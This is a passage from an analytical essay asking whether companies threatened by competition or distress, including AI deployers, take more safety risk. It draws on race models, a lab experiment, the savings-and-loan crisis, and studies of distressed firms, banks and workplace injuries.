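Pressure can also reduce care when nobody is behind. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models identical labs. In an illustrative scenario, three of them get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, while a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months. Gan sets the chance of catastrophe in a race at 75%. Removing the contest for commercial leadership closes more than 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, though the figure is lower if Gan first removes the labs' disregard for the danger they impose on each other. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita,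 Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting the same resources among more companies moves money from safety to speed. In a large enough market, companies race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off. Results like these could explain why a whole industry shortens its tests, but they give no reason to expect the threatened companies to shorten theirs most.

### Companies with something outside the race

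Race models generally leave out a company's other assets, which matter a great deal for a rich incumbent. Suppose a company that is behind in AI can launch a product without full testing. Skipping full testing raises its chance of winning a prize worth 100 from 10% to 30%, but carries a 5% chance of a disaster that would destroy the company. A start-up with no other business has an expected value of 10 if it tests fully and 28.5 if it doesn't, so it skips full testing. An incumbent with a separate business worth 1,000 has an expected value of 1,010 if it tests fully and 978.5 if it doesn't, so it tests.

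If whoever wins in AI also takes the incumbent's old customers, the incumbent keeps its 1,000 only if it wins. It then expects 110 with full testing and 313.5 without, so it has a stronger reason to hurry than the start-up had. Falling behind in AI is therefore not enough to make a profitable company reckless. Its managers would also have to believe that defeat would cost them the main business and that a faster launch would noticeably improve their chances. If skipping the tests raised the chance of winning only from 10% to 10.2%, the incumbent would do better to test, even with its whole business at stake.

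### Do people who fall behind take more risk?

In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, participants recruited online each played a company racing against one rival. In every round, a safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

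Unsafe play also paid better in each round. Two safe players earned 1 unit each and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If only one player was unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. But the winner could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. At the 60% maximum, a player who made one unsafe move in a nine-round race against an entirely safe opponent won the full prize with a less than 7% chance of a setback.

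Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but both groups chose unsafe development about 56% of the time. They also expected people's willingness to gamble, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't. A third group, added later with a maximum risk of 10%, chose unsafe development 64% of the time, significantly more than the other two.

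The finding about falling behind comes from exploratory regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. In rounds that followed safe play by both sides, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect is significant only in the full specification, which controls for a player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the coefficients have the opposite sign, with the odds roughly a fifth higher for each extra step of lead. The difference between the two situations was significant (p = 0.011 in the full specification).

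Simpler regressions, which estimate a single effect of position for all rounds, also suggest the opposite of the paper's title. Players who were ahead were slightly more likely to play unsafe, though the difference was not significant at the 5% level. Winners also played unsafe more often than losers. Unsafe moves were faster, so habitual risk-takers tended to get ahead, and both patterns could appear even if leading doesn't make people careless. The same tendency could hide a real effect of falling behind. Controlling for the first move removes some of this distortion but probably not all of it.

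The opponent's last move was a much better predictor in these regressions. In the simpler versions, an opponent's unsafe move more than doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development next. But a different type of regression, which Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, makes this result less secure. In that regression, the player's own last move was the strongest predictor, while the opponent's last move (p = 0.057) and race position (p = 0.064) both narrowly missed significance.

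The game's rules gave people who were far behind an extra reason to play unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of language models playing the same game, notes that a company that finishes behind never faces the setback. A player with no hope of winning could therefore earn more from unsafe play without that risk. Real companies that fall behind still face risk, since the victims of a dangerous product can sue a company whether or not it leads the market.

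The title *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is stronger than the data can support. "Drives" implies causation, but the paper warns against reading its regressions as causal. The effect of being ahead or behind also reverses depending on the player's previous move. The main regressions better support the conclusion that players copy a rival's unsafe move, which a company can do whether it is ahead or behind.

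## What did the savings-and-loan failures show?

The players in that experiment stood to lose a few pounds. In the 1980s, the owners of several hundred insolvent American savings institutions faced a similar choice with billions of dollars at stake, and what they did became the classic example of gambling for resurrection.

Savings-and-loan associations, also called thrifts, lent savers' deposits to home buyers. In 1980 there were about 4,000 federally insured thrifts with $604 billion in assets, according to *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, by the FDIC, the agency that insures bank deposits. Their mortgages ran for decades at fixed rates, while depositors could withdraw their money at short notice. This arrangement worked until interest rates rose sharply between 1979 and 1981. The rate on new thirty-year mortgages peaked at more than 18%, according to *The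 Failure and Survival of Thrifts* (Benston, Carhill and Olasov, 1991).

The rise in interest rates lowered the value of thrifts' mortgages and raised what they had to pay depositors. A $100,000 mortgage paying 8% might now sell for only $80,000, while the thrift still owed its depositors $100,000. If it had to pay those depositors 12% to keep them, it also lost $4,000 a year on the loan. The industry lost $4.6 billion in 1981 and $4.1 billion in 1982. By the end of 1982, 415 thrifts with $220 billion in assets were insolvent on their own books. One estimate based on market values put the insolvent share at two thirds of the industry, though Benston and colleagues think such figures may be too high, because thrifts and regulators expected interest rates to fall.

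The thrifts' later behaviour is better evidence of how a threat affects a company than a case like Cruise's, because reckless lending did not cause the thrifts' first crisis.

A national commission later estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion. The thrifts' insurance fund had $6.3 billion. Regulators left most of them open, and the eventual cost of the crisis was about $160 billion.

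The $135 billion difference doesn't measure the cost of gambling, because the final bill includes thrifts that were solvent in 1983 or did not yet exist, as well as losses from a property crash in the Southwest that would have hurt careful lenders too. The $25 billion figure may also be too low, because it assumes that the insolvent thrifts' debts exceeded their tangible assets by only 10%. A Congressional Budget Office study gives a better idea of the cost of delay. It estimated that failing to close thrifts in the year they first became insolvent accounted for over half of a $127 billion bill for 1980 to 1990. In *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, DeGennaro and Thomson also found that waiting cost significantly more. They took 996 thrifts that fell short of capital standards at the end of the 1970s and compared the estimated cost of dealing with them then with what regulators eventually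 spent or expected to spend.

### Why insolvent thrifts could keep going

Insolvent thrifts could keep borrowing, unlike most insolvent companies, because the government guaranteed their deposits. In 1980 Congress raised the guarantee from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. Savers had no reason to ask what a thrift did with their money, so a failing thrift could attract more of it by offering a higher rate, often through brokers who divided large sums into fully insured pieces. The insurance fund charged safe and risky thrifts the same premium, whereas a wary lender would have charged the risky ones more.

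Regulators also let owners put less of their own money at risk. The minimum capital fell from 5% of insured deposits to 4% in November 1980 and 3% in January 1982, and new thrifts could start with less. With $2 million of capital, the owners of a new thrift could build up $1.3 billion in assets by the end of its first year. A 1% loss on those assets would have been $13 million, more than six times what the owners had put in.

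Accounting rules made weak thrifts look stronger. If a healthy thrift took over the one that held the $80,000 mortgage and owed $100,000, it could record the $20,000 shortfall as an asset called goodwill and write it off over as long as 40 years. Meanwhile, laws passed in 1980 and 1982 let thrifts lend far more for land and construction, including loans for the full appraised value of a developer's project.

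The last condition was forbearance, a regulator's decision to let a company that fails its requirements keep operating. Officials hoped that lower interest rates would make the thrifts solvent again, and the Reagan administration opposed spending cash to close them. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost...* offers a less generous explanation, which is that lenient accounting kept the losses off the insurance fund's books and so protected the careers of the people who ran it. Supervision also weakened. After the regulator moved a regional office to Dallas in 1983, examinations in that region fell by a third. By 1988, the thrifts that the fund dealt with had been insolvent for an average of 42 months, according to *Risk-Shifting, Regulation, and Government Assistance* (Sharma and Banerjee, 2019).

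Between 1982 and 1985, thrifts' assets grew by 56%, more than twice the rate at banks. Home loans and other mortgages fell from 78% of their assets in 1981 to 56% in 1986. But these figures cover the whole industry, including healthy thrifts, which had the same new powers. Nearly 500 new thrifts also opened between 1980 and 1986, many under owners attracted by the chance to grow fast with little capital. Researchers had to compare thrifts with one another to find out whether being close to failure made a difference.

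### Did the weakest thrifts take the most risk?

Investors, at least, behaved as though gambling benefited the shareholders of the riskiest thrifts. *Ex ante risk and ex post collapse of S&Ls in the 1980s*, by Brewer and Mondschean, describes Brewer's 1992 study of 63 publicly traded thrifts and holding companies from 1981 to 1987. Brewer compared the 40% that appeared most likely to fail with the 40% that appeared least likely to. When a thrift in the riskiest group moved money from home loans into commercial property, land development or business loans, its shareholders made a one-time gain. The same move had no significant effect in the safest group. The option argument predicts this difference.

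But a reward for gambling doesn't prove that weak thrifts gambled more. At the end of 1987, commercial property loans made up 13.0% of assets in the riskiest group and 8.9% in the safest, while land-development loans made up 3.7% and 2.7%. Brewer and Mondschean say the two groups' investments were not dramatically different. The groups differed more in capital, which had been lower in the riskiest group since at least 1984.

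Brewer and Mondschean's own study of 75 thrifts from 1987 to 1989 found the same pattern of rewards for junk bonds, which are high-interest loans to risky companies. It also found that depositors whose accounts were too large for the insurance to cover demanded higher interest rates from thrifts with more junk bonds and development loans. They did so before junk-bond prices fell in 1989, so people who could lose their money evidently noticed the risk.

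In *Troubled Savings and Loan Institutions*, DeGennaro, Lang and Thomson (1991) followed the 300 largest thrifts whose capital was below 5% of assets at the end of 1979. By the end of 1989, regulators had closed 25% of them and another 30% had merged. 32% were still open but had not rebuilt their capital, and only 13% had recovered.

In 1979, DeGennaro and colleagues' statistical tests couldn't distinguish the thrifts that would recover from the others. By the middle of 1985 the two groups had diverged:

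| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in assets, 1979–85 | 28.3% | 37.4% |
| Ordinary retail deposits as a share of assets, mid-1985 | 75% | 54% |

The thrifts that didn't recover also held more land loans, commercial property loans and junk bonds, though these earned them no significant extra income. The recovered thrifts looked safer, so some thrifts in similar trouble must have chosen caution. If both groups had taken the same gamble and only the recovered thrifts had won, the two groups should have looked equally risky.

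The study can't show how many weak thrifts gambled, because it groups them by how they ended up, and a thrift that gambled was more likely to end up in the second group. It also has no healthy thrifts for comparison. It does show that nobody looking at the accounts in 1979 could have told which thrifts would use extra time well, so DeGennaro and colleagues call forbearance a long-shot bet at best. In 1991, Congress passed a law that began to remove weak institutions' incentives to add risk.

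Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, offers an explanation of why some thrifts gambled and others became careful. In 1986, a collapse in oil prices and a change in federal tax law, neither caused by the thrifts, led to a property crash in Texas that wiped out the average Texas thrift's profit. Gan compared the change in risk-taking at Texas thrifts after the crash with the change at thrifts in the rest of the country. Gan measured risk by direct investment in property and by brokered deposits, which tend to fund rapid growth.

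| Average share of assets | Texas, 1984 | Texas, 1987 | Other states, 1984 | Other states, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct property investment | 0.96% | 2.28% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| Brokered deposits | 3.96% | 7.68% | 1.40% | 1.14% |

Both measures roughly doubled in Texas and barely changed elsewhere. Among the Texas thrifts, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles of direct property investment widened from 2.6% of assets to 6.4%. Gan estimated franchise value mainly from a thrift's past profits and the number of local competitors. City thrifts with a higher franchise value tended to reduce their risk, while those with a lower franchise value tended to increase it. Rural thrifts, which the crash mostly spared, showed no such pattern.

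Gan's study is probably the most useful of the thrift studies for judging threatened incumbents, because it follows companies through a shock they didn't cause and compares them with others. But its measures of risk are open to doubt. Gan treats direct property investment as a sign of gambling, whereas Brewer and Mondschean found that thrifts with more of it had steadier share prices. The link between franchise value and brokered deposits was only marginally significant until Gan accounted for debt levels and for thrifts that had failed.

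If government help encouraged gambling, ending it should have made thrifts more careful. In 1989 Congress abolished the thrifts' insurance fund, which had kept some failed thrifts going with financial assistance. A new agency only sold or closed failed thrifts. Sharma and Banerjee compared 1,015 thrifts in the two years before the change and the two years after. Their statistical model sorted the thrifts into two groups by how they responded. The group they interpret as riskier moved towards securities, which are safer and easier to sell than loans. The yearly change in that group's securities as a share of assets rose by about 5 percentage points relative to the other group.

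That fits the idea that assistance had encouraged risk, but the same law raised capital requirements and banned junk bonds, so the end of assistance may not have been the cause. The sample also leaves out every thrift that failed before 1989, probably including the most reckless. The "riskier" thrifts that moved into securities had little capital, but they were large and profitable, so they may not have felt threatened.

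Sharma and Banerjee also compared stock thrifts, whose shareholders keep the profits, with mutual thrifts, whose depositors own them but gain little from a successful gamble. After 1989 the stock thrifts moved further towards securities than the mutuals, which suggests that their shareholders had earlier been shifting risk to the insurance fund. But the stock thrifts also increased their construction lending relative to the mutuals, so they didn't become safer in every respect.

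Ownership mattered again twenty years later. Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger (2025), in *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust*, found that 11.5% of stock thrifts failed between 2007 and 2013, against 2.3% of mutuals, although both kinds had insured deposits and operated under the same rules. The stock thrifts had mostly added more risk during the 2001–2006 boom, when few were in trouble. Insured deposits and owners who keep the profits can apparently lead to risky lending even when the company is not under threat.

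### Gambling or looting?

Akerlof and Romer (1993) argued in *Looting* that many owners took money out of their thrifts expecting them to fail, rather than gambling in the hope that they would survive.

In the simplest version of their argument, V is a thrift's true value and M is the most its owner can take out of it. The owner does best by running the thrift well if M is less than V. But if M is greater, the owner takes M, lets the thrift default, and has no reason to care whether its loans are good.

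A thrift worth 10 could raise 1,000 in insured deposits and lend it to developers who would repay only half. From 1979, regulators let thrifts count fees of up to 2.5% of a loan as immediate income, so the thrift could report 25 in fees. If the owner could pay all of that out as a dividend, the owner would have 25 instead of 10. The thrift would be left 490 short, and the insurance fund would have to cover the gap. The owner's gain doesn't depend on luck, and the thrift was solvent at the start. Looting therefore doesn't require a threatened company, although it becomes more tempting as the company's value falls.

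The best evidence for looting is careless paperwork. An owner who needs some loans to be repaid will check who the borrowers are and keep records that help collect the debt. Akerlof and Romer note that many thrifts didn't verify what borrowers told them, or even have them fill out an application. When regulators closed Vernon Savings and Loan in Texas in 1987, 96% of its loans were in default, and most of the others had deferred interest, so no payment had yet come due. Owners could also extract money through private deals. In 1988, the company Southmark traded a group of businesses to its own thrift for property. An investment bank valued the businesses at $140.6 million, but by 1990 it was clear that they had been worth less than nothing.

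Black (2014), who was deputy director of the national commission that investigated the failures, complains in *Finance Refuses to Take Akerlof and Romer Seriously about Looting* that economists have neglected looting as an explanation. However, DeGennaro and colleagues found that thrifts that didn't recover spent no more on directors' fees, offices or travel than those that did. This is weak evidence against looting, since an owner who can take millions through a property swap doesn't need to inflate such expenses. In its history of the crisis, the FDIC acknowledges a good deal of fraud but considers high-risk development lending the main cause of failures after 1982.

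Much of the other evidence fits both accounts. Gamblers and looters both want rapid growth, and both make loans that go bad. Even the split that Gan found in Texas could result from either, because the owner of a valuable thrift gains more by keeping it in business than by looting it. Brewer's finding about share prices fits gambling better, because outside shareholders gain when a weak thrift takes on more risk but would gain little from a private deal that benefits only the person in control.

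The two explanations may apply to different thrifts. Akerlof and Romer find looting mainly where one person or parent company controlled the thrift, which the rules had prevented until the 1980s, while Brewer studied thrifts with publicly traded shares. None of these studies counts how many thrifts were of each kind. Some of the cost of the crisis came from theft by people whose companies were not necessarily in danger, so desperate gambling does not explain all of it.

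### How an AI deployer differs from a thrift

AI deployers most clearly lack the thrifts' insured funding. A thrift that was losing money could raise more from savers because their deposits were insured. An AI company that is losing money has to persuade investors or lenders who could lose everything. They can refuse or ask for a higher return, as the thrifts' uninsured depositors did. A very large company might be a partial exception. Akerlof and Romer say that governments may implicitly guarantee the debts of large or influential firms. If investors came to expect a government rescue of a leading AI company, they would have less reason to watch what it did with their money.

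Ordinary companies also don't get the forbearance that kept thrifts open for years. A company that can no longer pay its debts usually has to renegotiate with its creditors, often in bankruptcy court. A loss-making AI start-up can survive for a long time, but only while its investors keep funding it.

The parallel is closer for supervision. Thrift examiners knew how to check home loans but were poorly prepared for property development and junk bonds. Regulators who understand an incumbent's old business may be equally unprepared for its AI products. Thrift regulators also lowered capital standards when too many thrifts failed to meet them. AI developers have weakened some of their own safety commitments without needing a regulator's permission.

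Like the insurance fund, people whom an AI product might harm bear part of the risk without being able to charge for it. A thrift had to attract new deposits before it could make a larger gamble, but an incumbent with a billion users can expose all of them to a new product without raising any money. Its lack of insured funding therefore limits its safety risks less than its financial ones. The thrift studies can't show whether it would take those safety risks, because they measure loans and deposits, and a failed shopping centre cost the insurance fund money but didn't usually injure anyone.

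Google and Meta are more like the Texas thrifts that had valuable businesses to protect than the insolvent thrifts, and after the crash those Texas thrifts tended to become more careful. If AI destroyed the value of the companies' existing businesses, they would be more like the Texas thrifts with the least to protect, which were the most likely to add risk.

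## Do distressed companies usually gamble?

Outside the thrift industry, the average company in financial distress seems to become more cautious. Some distressed companies do gamble, mostly those in moderate trouble whose lenders have not yet taken control, and some of them choose risks that lenders can't easily see.

The question is hard to study because failed gambles also cause distress. In American company data from 1991 to 2011, Aretz and colleagues found that companies near default later moved into riskier industries. But after companies moved into riskier industries, their average probability of default also rose, by six percentage points more than other companies' over ten years. The better studies therefore use an outside event, such as a price crash or a storm, that pushes some companies towards default but has little effect on similar ones.

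### Oil companies that cut exploration

An oil company in distress can gamble by drilling an exploratory well in search of a new field or reservoir, instead of a development well in one it knows to be productive. Gilje collected figures on both kinds of spending at 184 American oil and gas companies from 1997 to 2010. About 26% of their exploratory wells failed, compared with 4% of their development wells. But in 13% of company-years, exploration added reserves worth ten times what it cost. Drilling a well takes one to a few months, so a big discovery could come in time to save a failing company.

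The companies with the most debt explored less. On average, exploration took 32% of a company's capital spending. This share was about 7 percentage points lower (21.6% of the average) in the most indebted quarter of company-years. It was about 8 percentage points lower (23.8% of the average) in the year before a bankruptcy, although only 16 companies in the sample went bankrupt.

Debt might not be the cause, since a company that already plans to take few risks can borrow more. Gilje therefore examined the price collapses of 1998 and 2008, when oil fell further short of forecasts than natural gas did. In January 2008, traders expected oil to cost about $94 a barrel that December, but it cost $41. Two companies with similar debts could fare differently depending on how much of each fuel they owned. The average estimated probability of default rose from 3% to 44% at the harder-hit companies,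 and from 4% to 18% at less affected companies with similar debts. Relative to the others, the harder-hit companies then cut exploration's share of their spending by about three quarters of the average company's share.

Lenders' influence probably explains part of this caution. The loan agreements contained covenants on the companies' finances, though none limited exploration. The cuts were concentrated in companies with tighter covenants, more bank debt and loans that came due sooner. Distressed companies may also prefer development wells because they need cash soon and a known reservoir is more likely to provide it.

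### Companies in moderate trouble

Eisdorfer (2008), in *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms*, came to a different conclusion by looking at when companies invest. A healthy company tends to postpone investment when the economy becomes more volatile, because it can learn more by waiting. The owners of a distressed company may prefer to invest anyway, because a wider spread of possible results makes their shares more valuable. As Aretz and colleagues report, Eisdorfer found that when volatility was higher, healthy companies invested less and distressed companies invested more. He inferred gambling from the timing of investment and did not measure how risky the projects were.

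Aretz and colleagues measured risk more directly, by treating each company as a portfolio of businesses. They estimated the portfolio's volatility using the share prices of companies that operated in only one industry. Because they held each industry's volatility constant, a company's estimated volatility changed only when its mix of businesses changed. For example, when Halliburton sold other businesses in 2007 to concentrate on oil and gas services, its estimated volatility rose from 27.1% to 36.3%.

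They then compared 178 companies in counties struck by hurricanes with companies elsewhere, over two years before and two years after each storm. Nobody can predict a hurricane's path long in advance, and many companies are not insured against the damage. The researchers also compared distressed companies with healthy ones hit by the same storms, because a hurricane can change a company's prospects without bringing it close to default.

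The companies that added risk were moderately distressed, with an average default probability of about 6%. After a hurricane, the volatility of their businesses rose by 1.2 percentage points, which was larger than at least 90% of the changes in the full sample. After subtracting the changes at healthy companies and at companies that escaped the storms, Aretz and colleagues estimated that a hurricane raised volatility by about 0.9 points for the company as a whole (p = 0.078) and 1.15 points for its new investment (p = 0.014). With further controls, both estimates were significant at the 5% level.

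Highly distressed companies, whose average default probability was 53%, did not add risk. In some of the regressions they appeared to reduce it, but that could be chance, because more than a quarter of the trials produced a more extreme result when the researchers randomly reassigned the storms among companies.

The moderately distressed companies mostly added risk by closing safer businesses, and they moved towards industries with poorer growth prospects. Many later failed. The table shows the share of companies that failed between the third and tenth years after a storm.

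| | Not struck by a hurricane | Struck by a hurricane |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately distressed | 23% | 35% |
| Highly distressed | 33% | 29% |

Storm damage alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, because it should have raised the failure rate of the highly distressed companies too.

Creditor control may explain why the most distressed companies held back. In the two years before a hurricane, 52% of them had broken a loan covenant, compared with 18% of the moderately distressed companies. Among the moderately distressed, companies that had not broken a covenant raised their risk by about 1 point after a hurricane, while those that had broken one cut theirs by about 2. Both changes were statistically significant, but the second group must have been very small, since hurricanes hit only 178 companies in the whole sample.

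*Do Firms Gamble for Resurrection from COVID-19?* (2024) found a similar pattern among Chinese companies. Compared with companies that the pandemic affected less, hard-hit companies increased their debt and risk-taking, mainly those with moderate difficulty raising money and weaker political connections.

Some of Gilje's results are harder to fit into this pattern. The caution of the harder-hit oil companies does fit, because their average default probability was 44%, closer to that of the highly distressed group in the hurricane study. But Gilje also found less exploration across the most indebted quarter of company-years, and many of those companies were probably less desperate. Oil companies' banks may have watched them more closely.

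### Risks that lenders don't see

Lenders can restrain a company only if they know it is in trouble. In *Can Creditors Restrict Managerial Investment Behavior in Distressed Firms?*, Pryshchepa, Aretz and Banerjee (2012) compared companies' true distress, measured by the number of years until bankruptcy, with their apparent distress, measured by a standard score calculated from their accounts. Only the companies that had concealed their problems shifted towards risk.

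To limit a company's risk-taking, lenders also have to know where it occurs. Chen and Duchin (2019), in *Do Nonfinancial Firms Use Financial Assets to Risk-Shift?*, studied 122 oil and gas companies around the oil-price crash of 2014. Like Gilje, they found no increase in exploration at heavily indebted companies. They also examined what the companies did with their financial reserves, which covenants didn't restrict and which often appeared in the accounts as cash.

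Companies with large short-term debts held 21% of these reserves in shares, corporate bonds, mortgage-backed securities and similar assets in 2013, and 33% in 2016. The increase was concentrated in companies with little collateral and in those that had not hedged against a fall in the oil price. At heavily indebted companies without hedges, the proportion rose from 26% to 45%. Companies that took more risk with their reserves tended to take less in their drilling. Chen and Duchin suggest that these companies were substituting financial risk for drilling risk, because securities can pay off sooner than a well.

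At the companies with large short-term debts, the riskier assets were a modest share of total assets, growing from 2.2% to 4.8%. Chen and Duchin also counted everything except cash, money-market securities and government debt as risky, so even a bond from a very safe company would qualify. The final version, published in 2024, has a different title, *Do Nonfinancial Firms Use Financial Assets to Take Risk?*, which leaves open whether creditors lost from the risk-taking.

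Short-term debt seems to have opposite effects in the two oil studies. It was associated with less exploration in Gilje's and with riskier reserves in Chen and Duchin's. Both effects are plausible. A loan that falls due soon lets the lender refuse more money early, so the company avoids risks the lender can see. But the deadline also makes a quick, inconspicuous gamble more attractive.

Banks had a similar choice in 2022, when rising interest rates reduced the value of their long-term bonds. They could buy hedges, which are contracts that pay out when rates rise. *Book Value Risk Management of Banks* (Granja, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) found that the riskier banks reduced their hedging as rates went up. Silicon Valley Bank had hedged about 12% of its securities at the end of 2021 and only 0.4% a year later, shortly before it collapsed. A weak bank could sell hedges that had become profitable,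 taking the gain at once and betting that rates would soon fall.

Granja and colleagues call this explanation speculation. A bank might also sell a profitable hedge just to report better earnings. They have stronger evidence that weak banks hid their losses. In 2021 and 2022, banks moved nearly $1 trillion of securities into an accounting category that doesn't show falls in market value. More than 10% of banks that got over half their funding from uninsured deposits did this, compared with 1% of banks that got less than a fifth of their funding that way. Banks that state regulators helped to supervise were also more likely to do it than banks under national regulators alone.

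### The average distressed bank

Most distressed banks do not seem to have gambled. Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz (2019), in *Do Distressed Banks Really Gamble for Resurrection?*, studied nearly every American commercial bank in 1985–1994 and 2005–2014. They classed a bank as distressed if it was in the bottom tenth for both equity, the part of its assets not financed with debt, and Z-score, which compares the loss that would use up that equity with the usual swings in the bank's earnings. In both periods, distress raised a bank's chance of failing within three years by nearly 20 percentage points, when the average chance was about 2%.

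The distressed banks did the opposite of gambling, which would have meant attracting more deposits, lending more and paying out what they could to shareholders. In the earlier period, compared with other banks, their loans shrank by about 9% over the following year, their deposits by 9% and their dividends by 26%. They also lowered the interest rates they paid to depositors, and their equity rose by about 0.8% of assets. The later period looked similar, except that equity rose only about half as much during the financial crisis.

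The banks' measured risk fell as well. In the earlier period, the average distressed bank's Z-score rose by more than 80% within a year relative to other banks, and its earnings became steadier. Both measures probably exaggerate the change. A bank can enter the distressed group because it had an unusually turbulent year, and the next year will tend to look calmer whatever its managers do. The fall in lending and dividends is more convincing because it reflects managers' decisions.

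Many of these banks also still had equity to lose. In the earlier period, at least three quarters of the distressed observations showed equity above 3% of assets on the bank's own books, whereas hundreds of thrifts in the early 1980s had no equity left. The study doesn't cover thrifts, so its results for commercial banks and the results of the thrift studies can both be right.

An average can also hide a reckless minority. Suppose 100 distressed banks start with equal amounts of risky lending, then 90 cut theirs by 10% and ten increase theirs by 50%. The group's risky lending falls by 4%, yet ten banks have gambled, and they may cause most of the losses. Ben-David and colleagues think some banks probably did gamble. Their study shows that the typical distressed bank doesn't, but a regulator worried about disasters may care more about the exceptions.

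Regulation might explain the caution, since supervisors can order a weak bank to stop paying dividends. The 1991 law required regulators to act sooner against weak banks, but distressed banks behaved much the same before it. The results for the later period also held when the researchers excluded banks under that law's restrictions. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that other pressures matter too, such as managers' reputations and customers' reluctance to deal with a bank that might fail. But banks had supervisors in both periods, so the study can't show how banks would behave without supervision.

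### New Century's interest-only loans

New Century, an American lender to people with weak credit, may have been one of the exceptions. *The Risk-Shifting Hypothesis* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2012) used the company's internal records to study what happened after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in spring 2004. The company sold most of its loans but had recently kept about a fifth, which it financed largely with debt. Higher rates raised its borrowing costs and made its customers less likely to repay.

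In 2004, interest-only loans grew from 2% of New Century's new lending to 20%. These borrowers paid no principal at first, and after two years their payments jumped. Many would then need a new loan, which they could get only if their house had risen in value. The company was therefore betting on house prices. A fall in prices would probably have bankrupted it anyway through the loans it already held, so its owners had little more to lose if the new loans failed too.

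New Century also lent more in places where house prices tended to move with the value of its existing loans. Landier and colleagues see this as further evidence that it chose risks that would cause losses only when it was already ruined. But a company that expanded in its strongest markets could show much the same pattern. New Century's dividends also rose from 6% of profits before 2004 to 95% in early 2005, which is consistent with risk-shifting.

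Black (2015) argues in *The Worst of the Worst of the Worst* that New Century was a fraud and that gambling had nothing to do with it. An earlier version of the study, *Going for broke* (2010), dismissed looting partly because the founders' shares rose in value from $42 million in 2001 to $147 million in 2005. Black replies that fictitious profits had inflated the share price. The study also noted that the founders had sold fewer shares than they received, but Black says that fraudulent executives may face limits on selling or may wait too long to sell.

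According to the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, New Century's chief credit officer said the company had "no standard for loan quality" in 2004. One former underwriter said managers approved nine out of ten loans that the underwriter had recommended refusing. Similar carelessness was the best evidence of looting at the thrifts. In 2009, American securities regulators brought civil fraud charges against three former New Century executives, who settled the following year for about $1.5 million.

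The dates also weaken the gambling explanation, because former employees said New Century began relaxing its standards in 2003, before interest rates rose. The sudden growth of interest-only loans in 2004 still fits a reaction to a threat, and executives who misled investors could also have been betting on house prices. But it is hard to tell how much of New Century's lending came from distress, and its history is weak evidence about how other companies respond to a threat.

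### What this predicts for an AI deployer

An AI deployer with no debt has no bank covenants to restrain it, but it also has no creditors to bear its losses, so it lacks the usual motive for risk-shifting. A company with substantial debt on loose terms is more worrying, because its owners have that motive and few covenants restrain them. Even then, managers may hold back to protect their own careers, so loose terms make gambling more likely but far from certain.

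The hurricane study suggests that a company in moderate trouble, such as a publisher that has lost readers to AI but still meets the terms of its loans, is more likely to bet on a risky AI product than one whose lenders have already stepped in. A company as rich as Google is most like the healthy companies in that study, whose risk hardly changed after a hurricane. The studies of distress therefore give no reason to expect such a company to gamble, even if its main business is shrinking.

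None of these studies measured harm to users or outsiders, so predictions about safety risk are less certain. But the studies of hidden risk suggest that a company under pressure will take more risk where outsiders can't see it. Lenders and investors will usually notice a large acquisition or an expensive new data centre, but they are much less likely to notice that a deployer has shortened a trial or stopped having employees check the system's output.

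New Century's loans suggest that timing could also matter. If a deployer will run out of money within a year unless its new product succeeds, its owners have little reason to worry about harm that would take three years to emerge. If the product fails, the company won't be around to pay for the harm. If it succeeds, the owners will have something to lose, but the product will already be in use by then.

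## Do companies short of money spend less on safety?

On average, companies with heavy debts or little cash seem to have more workplace injuries and product recalls, although the evidence on airline accidents is mixed. This appears to be mainly because they spend less on precautions, which is different from gambling. A shortage of cash could also explain the caution that Gilje found among indebted oil companies, since exploration and accident prevention both cost money now and bring benefits later.

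Safety spending is easy to cut. Cohn and Wardlaw (2013) point out in *The Effect of Firm Finances on Workplace Safety* that contracts oblige a company to pay its lenders, employees and suppliers, but seldom to replace an ageing machine or hold safety meetings. The benefits of such spending are hard to measure, and cutting it rarely disrupts a company's long-term plans. Economists call it underinvestment when a company passes up spending that would more than pay for itself. Owners may refuse to spend because the company's creditors would get the benefit, as Myers argued, or the company may be unable to raise the money.

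### Injuries at work

The most detailed evidence comes from *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016), which matches American injury records with the accounts of 2,251 companies. It covers 25,380 workplaces between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by 22% of its assets, a typical variation in the sample, the injury rate at its workplaces was about 5.6% higher the following year. For injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day, the increase was 6.5%.

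These figures compare each workplace with itself in other years, so lasting differences between workplaces can't explain them. Debt predicted injuries for at least two years, while injuries didn't predict later debt, which makes it less likely that the accidents caused the borrowing. But companies' cash holdings and cash flow didn't predict injuries in the same comparison, which weakens the case that a lack of cash is to blame. One possible reason is that safety spending uses up cash, so a careful company can look short of it.

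To get around this problem, Cohn and Wardlaw studied three events that changed companies' cash flow for reasons outside their control. In 2004, Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%, and they brought back $312 billion. In 2007 and 2008, lenders became reluctant to renew loans, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due then. Oil prices rose from about $25 a barrel in 2002 to more than $130 in 2008, then fell to the $40s in 2009. These swings changed how much money oil producers had for their other businesses, such as chemical plants.

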